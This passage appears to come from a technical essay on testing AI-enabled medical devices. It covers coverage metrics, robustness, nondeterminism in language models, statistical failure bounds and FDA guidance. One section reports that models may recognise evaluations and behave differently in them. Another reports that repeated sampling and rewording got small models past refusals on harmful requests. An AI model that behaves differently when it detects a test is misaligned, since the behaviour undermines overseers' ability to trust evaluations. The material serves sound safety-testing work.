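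More elaborate measures have their own problems. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading one, Neural Coverage, which is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls as testing increases. The measure's designers suggested counting only the tests that raise the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered it by up to 10.42 percent. The measure also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing, which was the main use of coverage in the FDA's 2002 guidance.

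Measures with a fixed threshold, such as neuron coverage, avoid these faults. But a tester who learns that a neuron has switched on doesn't know whether it should have, whereas the tester can look up the purpose of a line of ordinary code in the design.

### When one scan cannot stand for its neighbours

One pressure reading could stand for thousands because the pump's code ran the same commands on all of them and didn't use their exact values. A network also runs the same commands on every image, but its score depends on the exact value of every pixel. A correct answer on one scan therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer on another that looks the same to a radiologist.

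Microscope images of tissue allow a clean test of this because they have no right way up. Rotating an image in quarter turns and mirroring it gives eight versions that should all get the same diagnosis, so they form an ideal equivalence class. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (Chen, Foit and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's answer on a single version with its answer when its outputs were averaged over all eight. Across four sets of images, the two answers agreed 97.0 percent of the time for nine models trained on tissue and 91.2 percent for six general image models. On the hardest set, which had 31 classes of tissue, the figures were 95.6 and 83.0 percent.

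Chen and colleagues also found that turning an image moved the internal representations of both kinds of model by about the same amount. The tissue models changed their answers less often because their representations usually lay further from the boundary between one diagnosis and another. This distance predicted very well which images would get a different answer. So if a test input's representation is far from the boundary, the result may hold for the whole class of inputs it represents, and a tester can measure that distance. This works only for changes that the tester has thought of. When the researchers used images without standardised colours, the tissue models' average accuracy fell from 94.0 to 86.9 percent, a much larger effect than turning the image had.

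Earlier work had found the same weakness in general image models. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted photographs by a single pixel, as if the camera had moved very slightly, and found that this significantly changed leading models' internal representation of about 40 percent of test images. Their method reduced the share of images on which a one-pixel shift could fool a model to less than 5 percent, but lowered accuracy by 1 percent. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) traces the problem to pooling, in which a network summarises an image block by block. Moving the image by part of a block changes which pixels each summary covers, but accuracy recovers when the image moves by a whole block, because the blocks line up with the same content again.

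Scanner settings in hospitals can have a similar effect. A CT scanner turns its raw measurements into an image using a mathematical filter called a kernel, which can make the image softer or sharper. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* reports that changing the kernel altered an AI system's sensitivity to suspicious lung nodules, but changing the slice thickness made little difference. A tester dividing scans into equivalence classes for that system would have had no obvious reason to separate them by kernel but not by thickness.

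Image noise can also change a model's performance. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification* (Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou, 2026) tested an archived model on head CT slices from stroke patients, with five levels of simulated noise added. It measured how well the model ranked slices with damaged tissue above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.3. The model scored between 0.694 and 0.901, depending on the noise. The slices came from only ten patients, and the simulation did not reproduce real scanner noise, so the range is a rough guide at best.

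The most extreme results come from deliberate attempts to fool a model. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) describes five models trained on 30,000 CT images to find a target, and small changes to images calculated to mislead them. Changes too faint for a person to see misled the models up to about 75 percent of the time. Such changes would almost never occur by chance, so the result provides little evidence about how often a model fails in ordinary use. But it does show that a model can respond differently to images that look the same to a person.

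### Code review and retraining

Code review remains useful for the program around the model, which reads the scan file, adjusts its size and brightness, runs the network and compares the score with a threshold. A mistake in any of these steps can make a good model give wrong results. When Ghosal and colleagues wanted to test their models on a second hospital dataset, they first tried a version that its creators had already converted to ordinary picture files. The range of brightness did not match what their software required, so they went back to the original scanner files. Reviewers can catch such a mismatch, as they could the confusion between kilopascals and mmHg in the pump, but they cannot tell from reading the model's 12 million parameters that it mistakes fluid spaces for blood.

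Retraining also makes it difficult to choose which regression tests to run. After a change to the pump's software, a reviewer could follow the trace to find which tests to repeat. Retraining can change every parameter, so any part of the model's behaviour might change. Retraining changes the model even when no change is intended. Ghosal and colleagues trained the same network five times on the same scans, varying only the random seed, which sets, among other things, the starting values of some parameters. The five models' average score was 0.861, with a standard deviation of 0.028.

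A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose version 1 of the bleeding detector is right on 9,400 of 10,000 scans and version 2 on 9,500. Version 2 may have corrected 300 errors and introduced 200 new ones, so it could fail on a kind of scan for which a hospital had learned to trust version 1. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories, and in extreme cases they affect images on which the old model was highly confident. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that companies regularly update commercial products such as those for reading mammograms. Negative flips are therefore a practical concern for medical AI.

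Developers can reduce negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that train the new model to imitate the old one, or that keep the old model running and choose between the two answers case by case. A maker can also rerun every scan in its test set and count the negative flips, but this covers only the scans it kept. Because it cannot trace which other scans the change could affect, it has to treat the stored scans as a sample and estimate the rate of negative flips among the rest.

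### What good records make possible

Ghosal and colleagues' archived model shows what a maker loses without a controlled process. Only its parameters survived, so nobody could establish which scans its developers had trained it on, what they had trained it to detect, or how they had chosen the final version. The researchers could not rule out that the ten test patients had been in the training data, in which case the model might have done well by remembering them. They therefore described its results as an audit of that one model and drew no conclusions about new patients. For the networks they trained themselves, they logged the data, settings and random seeds, fixed their plan before testing, and ran the test only once.

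The same test scans therefore supported a much stronger conclusion when the records were good. A test result may be meaningless without process evidence, though process evidence alone cannot show that a trained model detects bleeding. A maker needs to know where its data came from, keep the test patients out of the training data, and know exactly which version it tested.

For a trained model, data and training can be treated as the process to assure. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) applies this idea to data. It requires manufacturers to plan, acquire, prepare, supply and retire their data under documented procedures, and to check every dataset against acceptance criteria before use. The data for formal verification must be separate from the data used for training and tuning. Manufacturers must also consider whether the data could contribute to a hazard. For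 example, a reviewer could see from the data, but not from the code, that no training scan came from a particular make of scanner.

The IEC lets the manufacturer choose the acceptance criteria, and the document covers data management, not the training run. It is an interim specification, which the IEC withdraws automatically after four years. The IEC acknowledges in its draft second edition of IEC 62304 that training data has its own life cycle, but leaves data quality to other documents. IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that a July 2026 working draft gives guidance on AI only in an annex that adds no requirements. A draft from CEN (2026), the European standards committee, gives guidance on applying ISO 14971, the risk management standard, to devices that use machine learning.

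Regulators are doing similar work. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), advises manufacturers to record where data came from and every change they made to it, so that they can trace an error in use back to its cause. The forum, in which regulators from different countries try to harmonise their approaches, does not intend the draft as regulation or guidance.

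Even well-kept data may not match the patients a model is used on. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a Google system detected more cancers than the first human reader in tests on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the threshold. The threshold is a single number in the surrounding program that any reviewer can read, but reading it would not have shown that it was wrong for those sites.

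Safeguards outside the model work as they do for any software. If a radiologist reads every head scan, a bleed that the model misses stays in the ordinary queue. Even if the maker assumes that the model always fails, the harm is limited to the delay when false alarms push other patients back. This no longer holds if the hospital lets the model clear scans that nobody then reads. The safeguard can also weaken gradually. IMDRF warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a system over one's own judgement, may develop over time and not appear in testing. A radiologist who has seen the model get 500 scans right may look less carefully at the next one, so the safeguard's failure rate depends on the model.

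### A model from another company

Many device makers buy or download a large general model and adapt it instead of training a network from scratch. Such a model fits the IEC 62304 category of software of unknown provenance (SOUP), which covers generally available software that was not developed for the device, and older software without adequate development records. IMDRF tells makers to follow good practice for SOUP when they use such a model. They should assess the supplier's credibility, the model's origin and version history, how often it changes, and its known limitations and biases.

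These checks reveal less about a model than about an ordinary component. The supplier of an operating system can publish a list of known faults and the conditions that trigger each one, and the device maker can check whether its product ever creates those conditions. A model's supplier may know that accuracy is lower for some group of patients but can't list the scans that will cause errors. IMDRF also points out that the training data for general models typically does not represent the patients a device is for, and that a device can get worse when the supplier changes the model. The device maker can prevent the second problem by keeping its own fixed copy of the model, if the supplier allows it.

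A maker may be unable to keep its test data separate from training data that somebody else collected. Chen and colleagues drew one of their test sets from a public cancer archive, and found that three of their nine tissue models had been trained on slides from the same archive. Those models had been trained without the diagnoses, and the main finding held when the researchers left them out. The researchers could run that check because the models' developers had disclosed their data sources. A maker whose supplier keeps no adequate records of how it collected its data has what the IEC defines as "data of unknown provenance", and may not be able to tell whether its test patients are new to the model.

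### Reading or proving what a model has learned

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its answers. If it could explain all of them, reviewers could inspect the explanations instead of the code. They can't rely on explanations that the model writes itself. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), researchers asked general AI models to diagnose brain MRI scans and report which slices showed the problem. When they altered the images or the wording of the question, the diagnoses changed but the reported slices stayed much the same, so a correct slice would not have warned a reviewer that the diagnosis was unstable.

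Another approach is to build a model that people can follow more easily. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares an interpretable image model, PixPNet, with an ordinary network. The researchers described images by ten yes-or-no features, changed some at random, and generated new images to match. When each feature had a 30 percent chance of changing, the models' most common answers matched the original label on only 9 percent of images for PixPNet and 12.5 percent for the ordinary network. The interpretable model was therefore no steadier than the other, although the mismatches are not an error rate, because changing three features in ten may well change what an image shows.

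Measurements taken inside a network have been more useful. Chen and colleagues found that the distance from the decision boundary helped predict which answers would change when they turned the image, but it did little better than chance at predicting whether the change would correct an error or cause one. A maker could use such a measurement to send doubtful scans to a person. An explanation could replace code review only if it covered everything the model responds to, because a dangerous fault could lie in any part left unexplained. IMDRF suggests that makers consider simpler models where explanation is critical, and expects that less explainable models may need more clinical evaluation.

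Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves in a certain way on every input in a defined set. For the bleeding detector, one could try to prove that the answer stays the same if no pixel in a given scan changes by more than a small amount. A successful proof would restore the equivalence class, because the result of one test would then hold for every scan within that range. But the proof would not cover the next patient's scan, which would differ by more than that amount.

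Large networks are also harder to verify. In many networks each neuron is either on or off, so the number of possible patterns doubles with every neuron, just as the number of paths through ordinary code can double with every decision. The first layer of ResNet-18 has about 800,000 of these on-or-off outputs for an image 224 pixels square. Verification tools avoid checking every pattern by calculating limits that cover many patterns at once, but loose limits can leave a true claim unproved. The certificates in *Interpretable but Fragile?* cover 400 images and changes to ten features. Ten yes-or-no features have only 1,024 combinations, so a computer could try them all.

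Some properties are easier to guarantee by design. Chen and colleagues built a network of about 12 million parameters whose structure ensures that it gives the same answer for all eight versions of an image produced by turning and mirroring it. The guarantee does not depend on what the network learns, and in their tests averaging over the eight versions made no difference to its accuracy on average. A maker of such a network could test one version of each image and legitimately count the other seven as tested, although the diagnosis could still be wrong for all eight. Proving that the model flags every bleed would require a mathematical definition of bleeding in pixels, which a faster or better verification tool would not provide.

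## What random and repeated tests show about a trained model

Nobody can tell by inspection or proof what a trained model will do with the next patient, so its maker has to find out by sampling. For the bleeding detector, the maker can draw scans at random and count the misses, because a scan always gets the same score. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so its maker has to sample the answers as well as the questions.

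### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a patient describes chest pain to an advice app, and at the word that determines the advice, the model gives "emergency" a probability of 97 percent and "routine" 3 percent. About three in every 100 patients who type exactly that description will get the wrong advice.

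A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most probable token. For a temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the 3 percent falls to about 0.1 percent. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding, so this patient always gets the right advice. But for another patient, the model may assign the wrong word a probability of 60 percent, and greedy decoding then makes the advice wrong every time instead of 60 percent of the time. Switching off the randomness removes occasional failures for some patients and makes them systematic for others, so it does not necessarily make failures rarer overall.

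The random choices come from an ordinary program that generates a sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. Fixing the seed removes this source of variation, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, but variation from rounding remains.

A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. To three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a difference can change a word in a model's answer. On one computer set-up, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, and the two answers differed from that word on.

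Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of questions processed together. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero.

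Servers usually process several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies this as the main reason online models' outputs vary. Batch size rises and falls with demand, so the advice a patient gets may depend on how many other people are using the server. Few testers would think to include that in an operational profile.

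Engineers can remove this variation too. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the programs that run language models have begun to adopt calculations whose results don't depend on the batch. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, found greedy decoding exactly reproducible on their own fixed system. A device maker that runs its own copy of a model can aim for the same reproducibility, but one that sends questions to another company's server depends on how that company runs it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes answers that still changed with the batch in late 2026.

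### How much clinical answers vary

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, worded its answers differently on up to 99 percent of runs. A difference in wording is a failure only if the advice also changes, because only then does it put a patient at risk.

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) measured how often a model is right on some runs and wrong on others when given the same case repeatedly. The study used 45 descriptions of symptoms that real people had posted online. Each was given ten times to 22 ChatGPT models, which had to choose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. One model, o4-mini-high, was right on every run for 21 cases, wrong on every run for four, and right on only some runs for the other 20, while gpt-4.5-preview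 was either always right or always wrong on each case. The amount of variation therefore differs greatly even between models from the same company.

A model can give a dangerous answer to a difficult case on one run and avoid it on another. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of six leading models of late 2025 on 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital, with each model given each case three times. Two emergency physicians graded the 972 answers and judged 44 of them, or 4.5 percent, to be dangerous. These came from 34 combinations of a case and a model, and in 31 of the 34, the model gave at least one answer that was not dangerous.

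One patient in that study seemed to have had a stroke but actually had a tear in the aorta, so anti-clotting drugs could be fatal. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each reasoned correctly on two runs and recommended such drugs on the third. Three runs are too few to distinguish occasional failures from nearly constant ones, because a model that fails on a case 90 percent of the time still has a 27 percent chance of giving at least one safe answer in three.

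Some systems act on patient records as well as answering questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two small models 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, and ran each task five times at each of two temperatures. With Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7, 43 tasks led to at least one order, such as a request for a test or a drug, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks, the model placed an order on some runs but not on others. In 28, a recorded value, a dose or the substance to measure varied between runs.

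The test's pass-or-fail verdict hid much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the model failed on all five runs but did different things each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues used compressed models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so their rates do not apply to the strongest models. But a single verdict could hide the same kind of variation in any model.

### Thirty descriptions, ten runs each

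Suppose the maker of the advice app draws 30 patient descriptions at random from the operational profile, runs each ten times, and sees no failures in the 300 answers. The reliability it can claim depends on how failures would be spread among the descriptions.

Let p_i be the chance that the model fails on description i. As before, p is the average of these chances over the operational profile. For one description drawn at random, the chance of ten clean runs is the average of (1 − p_i)^10. For 30 descriptions, the chance that all 300 runs are clean is that average raised to the power 30.

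At one extreme, the model either always fails or never fails on a given description, so every p_i is 1 or 0. The first run on each description then determines the other nine, so the maker has only 30 informative trials. Setting (1 − p)^30 equal to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound on p of about 9.5 percent. At the other extreme, every description has the same chance of failure. All 300 answers are then informative, and setting (1 − p)^300 equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 1 percent.

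| How the failures are spread | Informative trials | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| The model always fails on a description or never does | 30 | 9.5% |
| It fails on 30% of runs for some descriptions, and never for the rest | About 100 | 2.9% |
| It has the same chance of failing on every description | 300 | 1.0% |

Ordinary deterministic software, such as the dose calculator, belongs in the first row, and random hardware failure belongs in the last. If a failing memory chip corrupts one calculation in 10,000 regardless of the patient, 300 calculations for one patient are as informative as one for each of 300 patients. A language model can fall anywhere between those two rows, and repeated tests become more informative as its answers become more random.

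The maker needs varied descriptions of every case, because it cannot tell from one description whether the others have the same chance of failure. If it does not know how the failures are spread, it should claim no bound lower than 9.5 percent. No spread gives a higher bound, because the chance of passing all ten tests in a case, (1 − p_i)^10, is never more than the chance of passing one, 1 − p_i.

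Counting repeated answers to the same question as independent can make a result look far too precise. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, Morales Morillo, Iturralde Fernández and colleagues (2025) asked the model 30 questions about dental X-rays, 30 times each. They found 34.1 percent of the 900 answers fully correct and gave a 95 percent interval of 31.0 to 37.2 percent. But the model answered seven questions correctly every time and 14 never correctly. If the result is meant to apply to other questions of the same kind, the sample is the 30 questions, and the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way instead of 3. The 900 answers then give only as much information as about 35 to 40 independent ones.

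If new descriptions cost nothing, the best use of 300 answers is to run 300 descriptions once each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this from a variance formula. For N prompts with M answers each, the variance of the average is

(M × V_between + V_within) / (N × M),

where V_between measures how much prompts differ from one another and V_within how much answers to the same prompt differ. With the total N × M fixed, a larger M can only increase the variance.

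This is true even when most of the variation is between runs. In the emergency study, about 25 percent of the variance in a model's scores came from differences between cases and 75 percent from differences between runs. By the formula, running 162 different cases once each would have given an average with a third less variance than running 54 cases three times each.

But new cases usually take work to prepare. The hospital needed a panel of 28 physicians to choose its 54 cases. If preparing a case takes c times as much work as running and grading it once, the best number of runs per case is √(c × V_within / V_between). With c = 20 and the variances from that study, this is about eight. For a deterministic model, V_within is zero, so repeats add nothing, however much work new cases take.

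A maker might also design the product to run the model ten times on each case and give the most common answer. When Kopka and colleagues tried this, average accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. A majority vote selects the answer the model usually gives in each case, so it removes occasional right answers as well as occasional mistakes.

### What a bound takes for granted

As with ordinary software, an upper bound on the failure rate from a failure-free test holds only if future inputs come from the same mix as the test inputs, the program stays the same and the grader detects every failure. The maker of a language model also has to consider that users may try to cause failures and that the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

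*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) states some of these limits alongside its bound on the failure rate. Four language models translated requests into a formal engineering language, and a checking program sent errors back for correction. All 604 attempts ended without errors, which gives a failure rate below about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The paper limits this claim to requests like those tested and to its mixture of four models. If the attempts were divided evenly among the models, a company using only one of them would have about 151 relevant attempts and a bound of about 2 percent.

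### Patients unlike the test set

The effect of language is easy to test. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compares six models on the same clinical cases in English and Polish. GPT-5 did about equally well in both languages, but some other models did materially worse in Polish. When the researchers ran two of the models a second time, the scores changed much less between runs than the main results did between languages. Repeating the English cases would therefore have made the results look steady without revealing the weaker performance in Polish.

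Suppose the advice app passes a test on 299 English descriptions, which bounds its failure probability at 1 percent, but a tenth of its users write in Polish. If the maker knows nothing about how the app does in Polish, the overall failure probability could be as high as 10.9 percent (0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 100 percent). To claim 1 percent for Polish speakers, the maker has to test another 299 descriptions in Polish. The same applies to every other group that the model might treat differently, such as children or people with several illnesses, so the number of tests soon becomes large.

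The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its language. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compared models' ratings across repeats of the same prompt and across differently worded prompts. Repeated ratings agreed closely, with a typical correlation of 0.93, but the study's main measure had an average correlation of only 0.53 between wordings. A maker that writes its own test questions in one style therefore samples only a small part of what patients will type.

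### Users who look for failures

The failure probability p is an average over ordinary use. Someone who wants the model to fail can look for the inputs with the highest p_i and try them repeatedly. If an app wrongly approves a request for a sedative once in 1,000 tries, a patient who asks 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of getting it approved.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of persistence on 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help on 1.6 percent of them when it answered each once, using greedy decoding. When it answered each 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave harmful help at least once on 74 percent.

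Rewording was even more effective for some requests. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. They estimated that the model Phi-4 would comply with one request, on spreading xenophobic attitudes, about once in a million answers, and with the most successful rewrite of it about once in five.

The requests were not medical and the models were fairly small, but the results show why a bound from ordinary use does not cover deliberate misuse. The maker can test a separate profile of malicious inputs, as the FDA's 2002 guidance allows, though people may invent new tricks after the test. Limiting retries helps with random failures but protects less against a wording that works most of the time.

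### A model that changes after the test

A new version of a model needs its own test, just as a new version of the dose calculator does. Kopka and colleagues tested each model ten times on cases that included two emergencies. Both versions of gpt-5 missed the same emergency, one on two runs and the other on three. Every other model, including older ones and the later gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.2, recognised both emergencies on every run. Two cases are far too few to compare the models' safety, but they show that an update can introduce an occasional failure.

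Repeated runs help find such failures. If a maker had switched from an older model to gpt-5 and run that emergency once, it would have had a 70 to 80 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With ten runs, that chance would have been about 3 to 11 percent.

A maker may not know that the model has changed. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* tested several models once on each case, in February 2026. It did not repeat the test later because the companies might have changed the models in the meantime without documenting it. A different answer could then have come from either an update or run-to-run variation.

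*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends testing a locked version of the model, but the results apply to the model patients get only if it is the same version. The FDA can agree to certain updates in advance through a change control plan, but this does not make the old test results apply to the updated model.

### A model that recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose contributors include UK government researchers, describes how this could bias a test result in either direction. A model might behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

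Models' internal activity differs between test prompts and real-use prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. All six classifiers could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, scoring above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

It is less clear how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. An outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. But one study found that stating that they were in a test had little effect on what reasoning models did.

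None of this evidence comes from medical devices, and a network that only scores CT scans is less likely than a general language model to recognise a test and behave differently in it. If a model does so, a larger test cannot fix the problem, because 300,000 tests that the model recognises still measure only how it behaves in tests. The manufacturer can make the test harder to recognise by using real records in the format that hospital software sends. It can also run the model on current patients' data without letting the results affect their care, as researchers did with Google's breast screening system.

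### Answers that are hard to grade

Grading a page of medical advice requires judgment, whereas a dose calculation can be checked with a formula. The two physicians in the emergency study agreed only moderately on total scores (intraclass correlation 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more on the worst answers, and each independently confirmed 41 of the 44 that the study classed as dangerous.

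The failure rate also depends on the cutoff score for failure. The study scored each answer from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, next steps and treatment, and classed it as dangerous if any score was 2 or lower. GPT-5.1 gave dangerous answers on 7.4 percent of runs. The study also defined an ordinary failure as any score of 3 or lower, which raised the rate to about 26 percent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends extra checks on answers close to such a cutoff, because those answers have the most influence on the estimated rate.

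Many researchers use another language model as the judge, and its verdicts can also vary from run to run. If the judge wrongly fails 1 percent of good answers, even a perfect model has only a 5 percent chance of getting through a success-run test of 299 answers without a false alarm. A physician can review the few answers the judge rejects and remove the false alarms. Finding the failures the judge missed takes much more work, because they are among the hundreds of answers it accepted.

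Even a grader that follows fixed rules can be wrong about what would happen in practice. The simulated record system that Bellibatlu and colleagues used checks only whether an order is in a readable format, then returns a success message to the model. When the researchers sent orders to the actual record server, it rejected some that had gone to the wrong address. In a hospital, the patient would not have received what the model had ordered.

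### Estimating failures too rare to see

If a model gives a certain patient fatal advice once in 10,000 answers, 500 ordinary runs will probably not show it. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating how often rare events happen. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct the estimate for the alteration.

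Suppose the altered model gives the fatal advice once in ten answers. It is then about 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give each fatal answer, so each one counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 answers there will be about 50 fatal ones, which together count as 0.05 of a failure. The estimated failure rate of the original model is therefore 0.05 / 500, or one in 10,000.

In Angell and colleagues' experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear only about once in the 10,000 ordinary answers used as a reference. The method also requires a reliable judge and access to the model's parameters. The altered model has to produce the same kinds of failure as the original. If it mostly gives one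 kind of bad advice, the estimate can miss other kinds.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. A program generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose two out of 100 unfinished answers seem likely to end in fatal advice. The program can continue 50 copies drawn from those two, each with a weight of 0.02 / 50, and 50 drawn from the other 98, each with a weight of 0.98 / 50. The weights still add up to 1, and the estimated failure probability is the total weight of the answers that end in failure.

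Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups the answers. A single estimate can still be far off if the grouping is poor, because the program may discard the few answers that would have failed. Their version groups answers using the model's internal activity, so testers also need access to the model's internals.

Both methods estimate p_i, the probability of failure, for one fixed prompt. They reduce the number of runs needed for each patient description, but not the number of descriptions that need testing. An estimated failure rate of one in a million for one patient does not rule out another patient for whom the model fails every time.

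Searching for rare inputs is harder. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It reports that one search method often finds no inputs that trigger the rarest outputs, and so gives an estimate of zero. A maker could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate from tested prompts to a larger number. They estimate p_i for each prompt in a test set and fit a trend to the ten highest values. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest p_i by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 1,000 runs and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 100, that factor is two thirds. The forecast failure rate is then about 4.6 percent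 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 13 percent for the worst of 100,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34 percent were too low. That accuracy could help a maker decide where to look for failures, but a tenfold difference could make an acceptable medical risk unacceptable. The method also assumes that the test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. If the test set contains no prompts about newborns, its ten worst prompts cannot be used to estimate how often the model fails on such prompts.

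## What the FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

Makers of AI-enabled devices already give the FDA estimates of how often their models are wrong, along with the usual records of how they developed the software. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance the FDA issued on January 7, 2025, gives the fullest description of both. It covers what a maker should submit before selling a device that contains a trained model.

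The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version in the second tier of planned documents. The FDA has since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The draft adds to the 2023 guidance on premarket software submissions, so the maker of the bleeding detector would still submit a risk management file and software test results. It would also describe the model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one, and explain any differences between the version it tested and the version it plans to sell.

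### Data that can expose a wrong shortcut

The FDA considers a model part of the device's "mechanism of action", so it wants to know where the data came from. A model can learn a shortcut that works in the training data and fails elsewhere. In one of the FDA's examples, a model could score well by recognising the single instrument that produced all the images of diseased patients. In another, it could do so by recognising the ruler in the photographs of melanoma.

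Random testing cannot expose such a shortcut if it also works on the test images. The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and that the maker keep the test data away from the developers. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Makers who use foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the US.

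Each test case also needs a reference standard, the best available evidence of the patient's true condition. It corresponds to the test oracle in ordinary software testing. If clinicians supply the reference standard, the maker should report how many took part, what their qualifications were and how much they disagreed. The FDA recommends that labelers work without seeing one another's decisions.

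AI developers often use "validation" for the stage at which they adjust a model and choose among versions. The FDA asks makers to avoid that usage in submissions, because in device regulation the word means showing that the finished product meets its intended use. The difference matters because scores on the data used to choose a model tend to be too high. Developers picked the version that happened to do best on that data.

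### Estimates, subgroups and repeated measurements

The FDA wants the maker to fix its study protocol and statistical analysis before the test. The plan should justify the sample size and state what result counts as success. The FDA says makers usually judge the main results by two-sided 95 percent confidence intervals, and that it generally won't accept a main analysis based on the point estimate alone. If the goal is a sensitivity of 80 percent, the lower end of the interval has to be above 80 percent.

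This rule is stricter than it may seem because a two-sided 95 percent interval leaves only 2.5 percent at each end. A model whose true sensitivity is only 80 percent therefore has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing, which corresponds to 97.5 percent confidence in a success-run test. With no misses allowed, the maker would need ln(0.025) / ln(0.80) scans with bleeding, which rounds up to 17. Real studies use many more because their models miss some.

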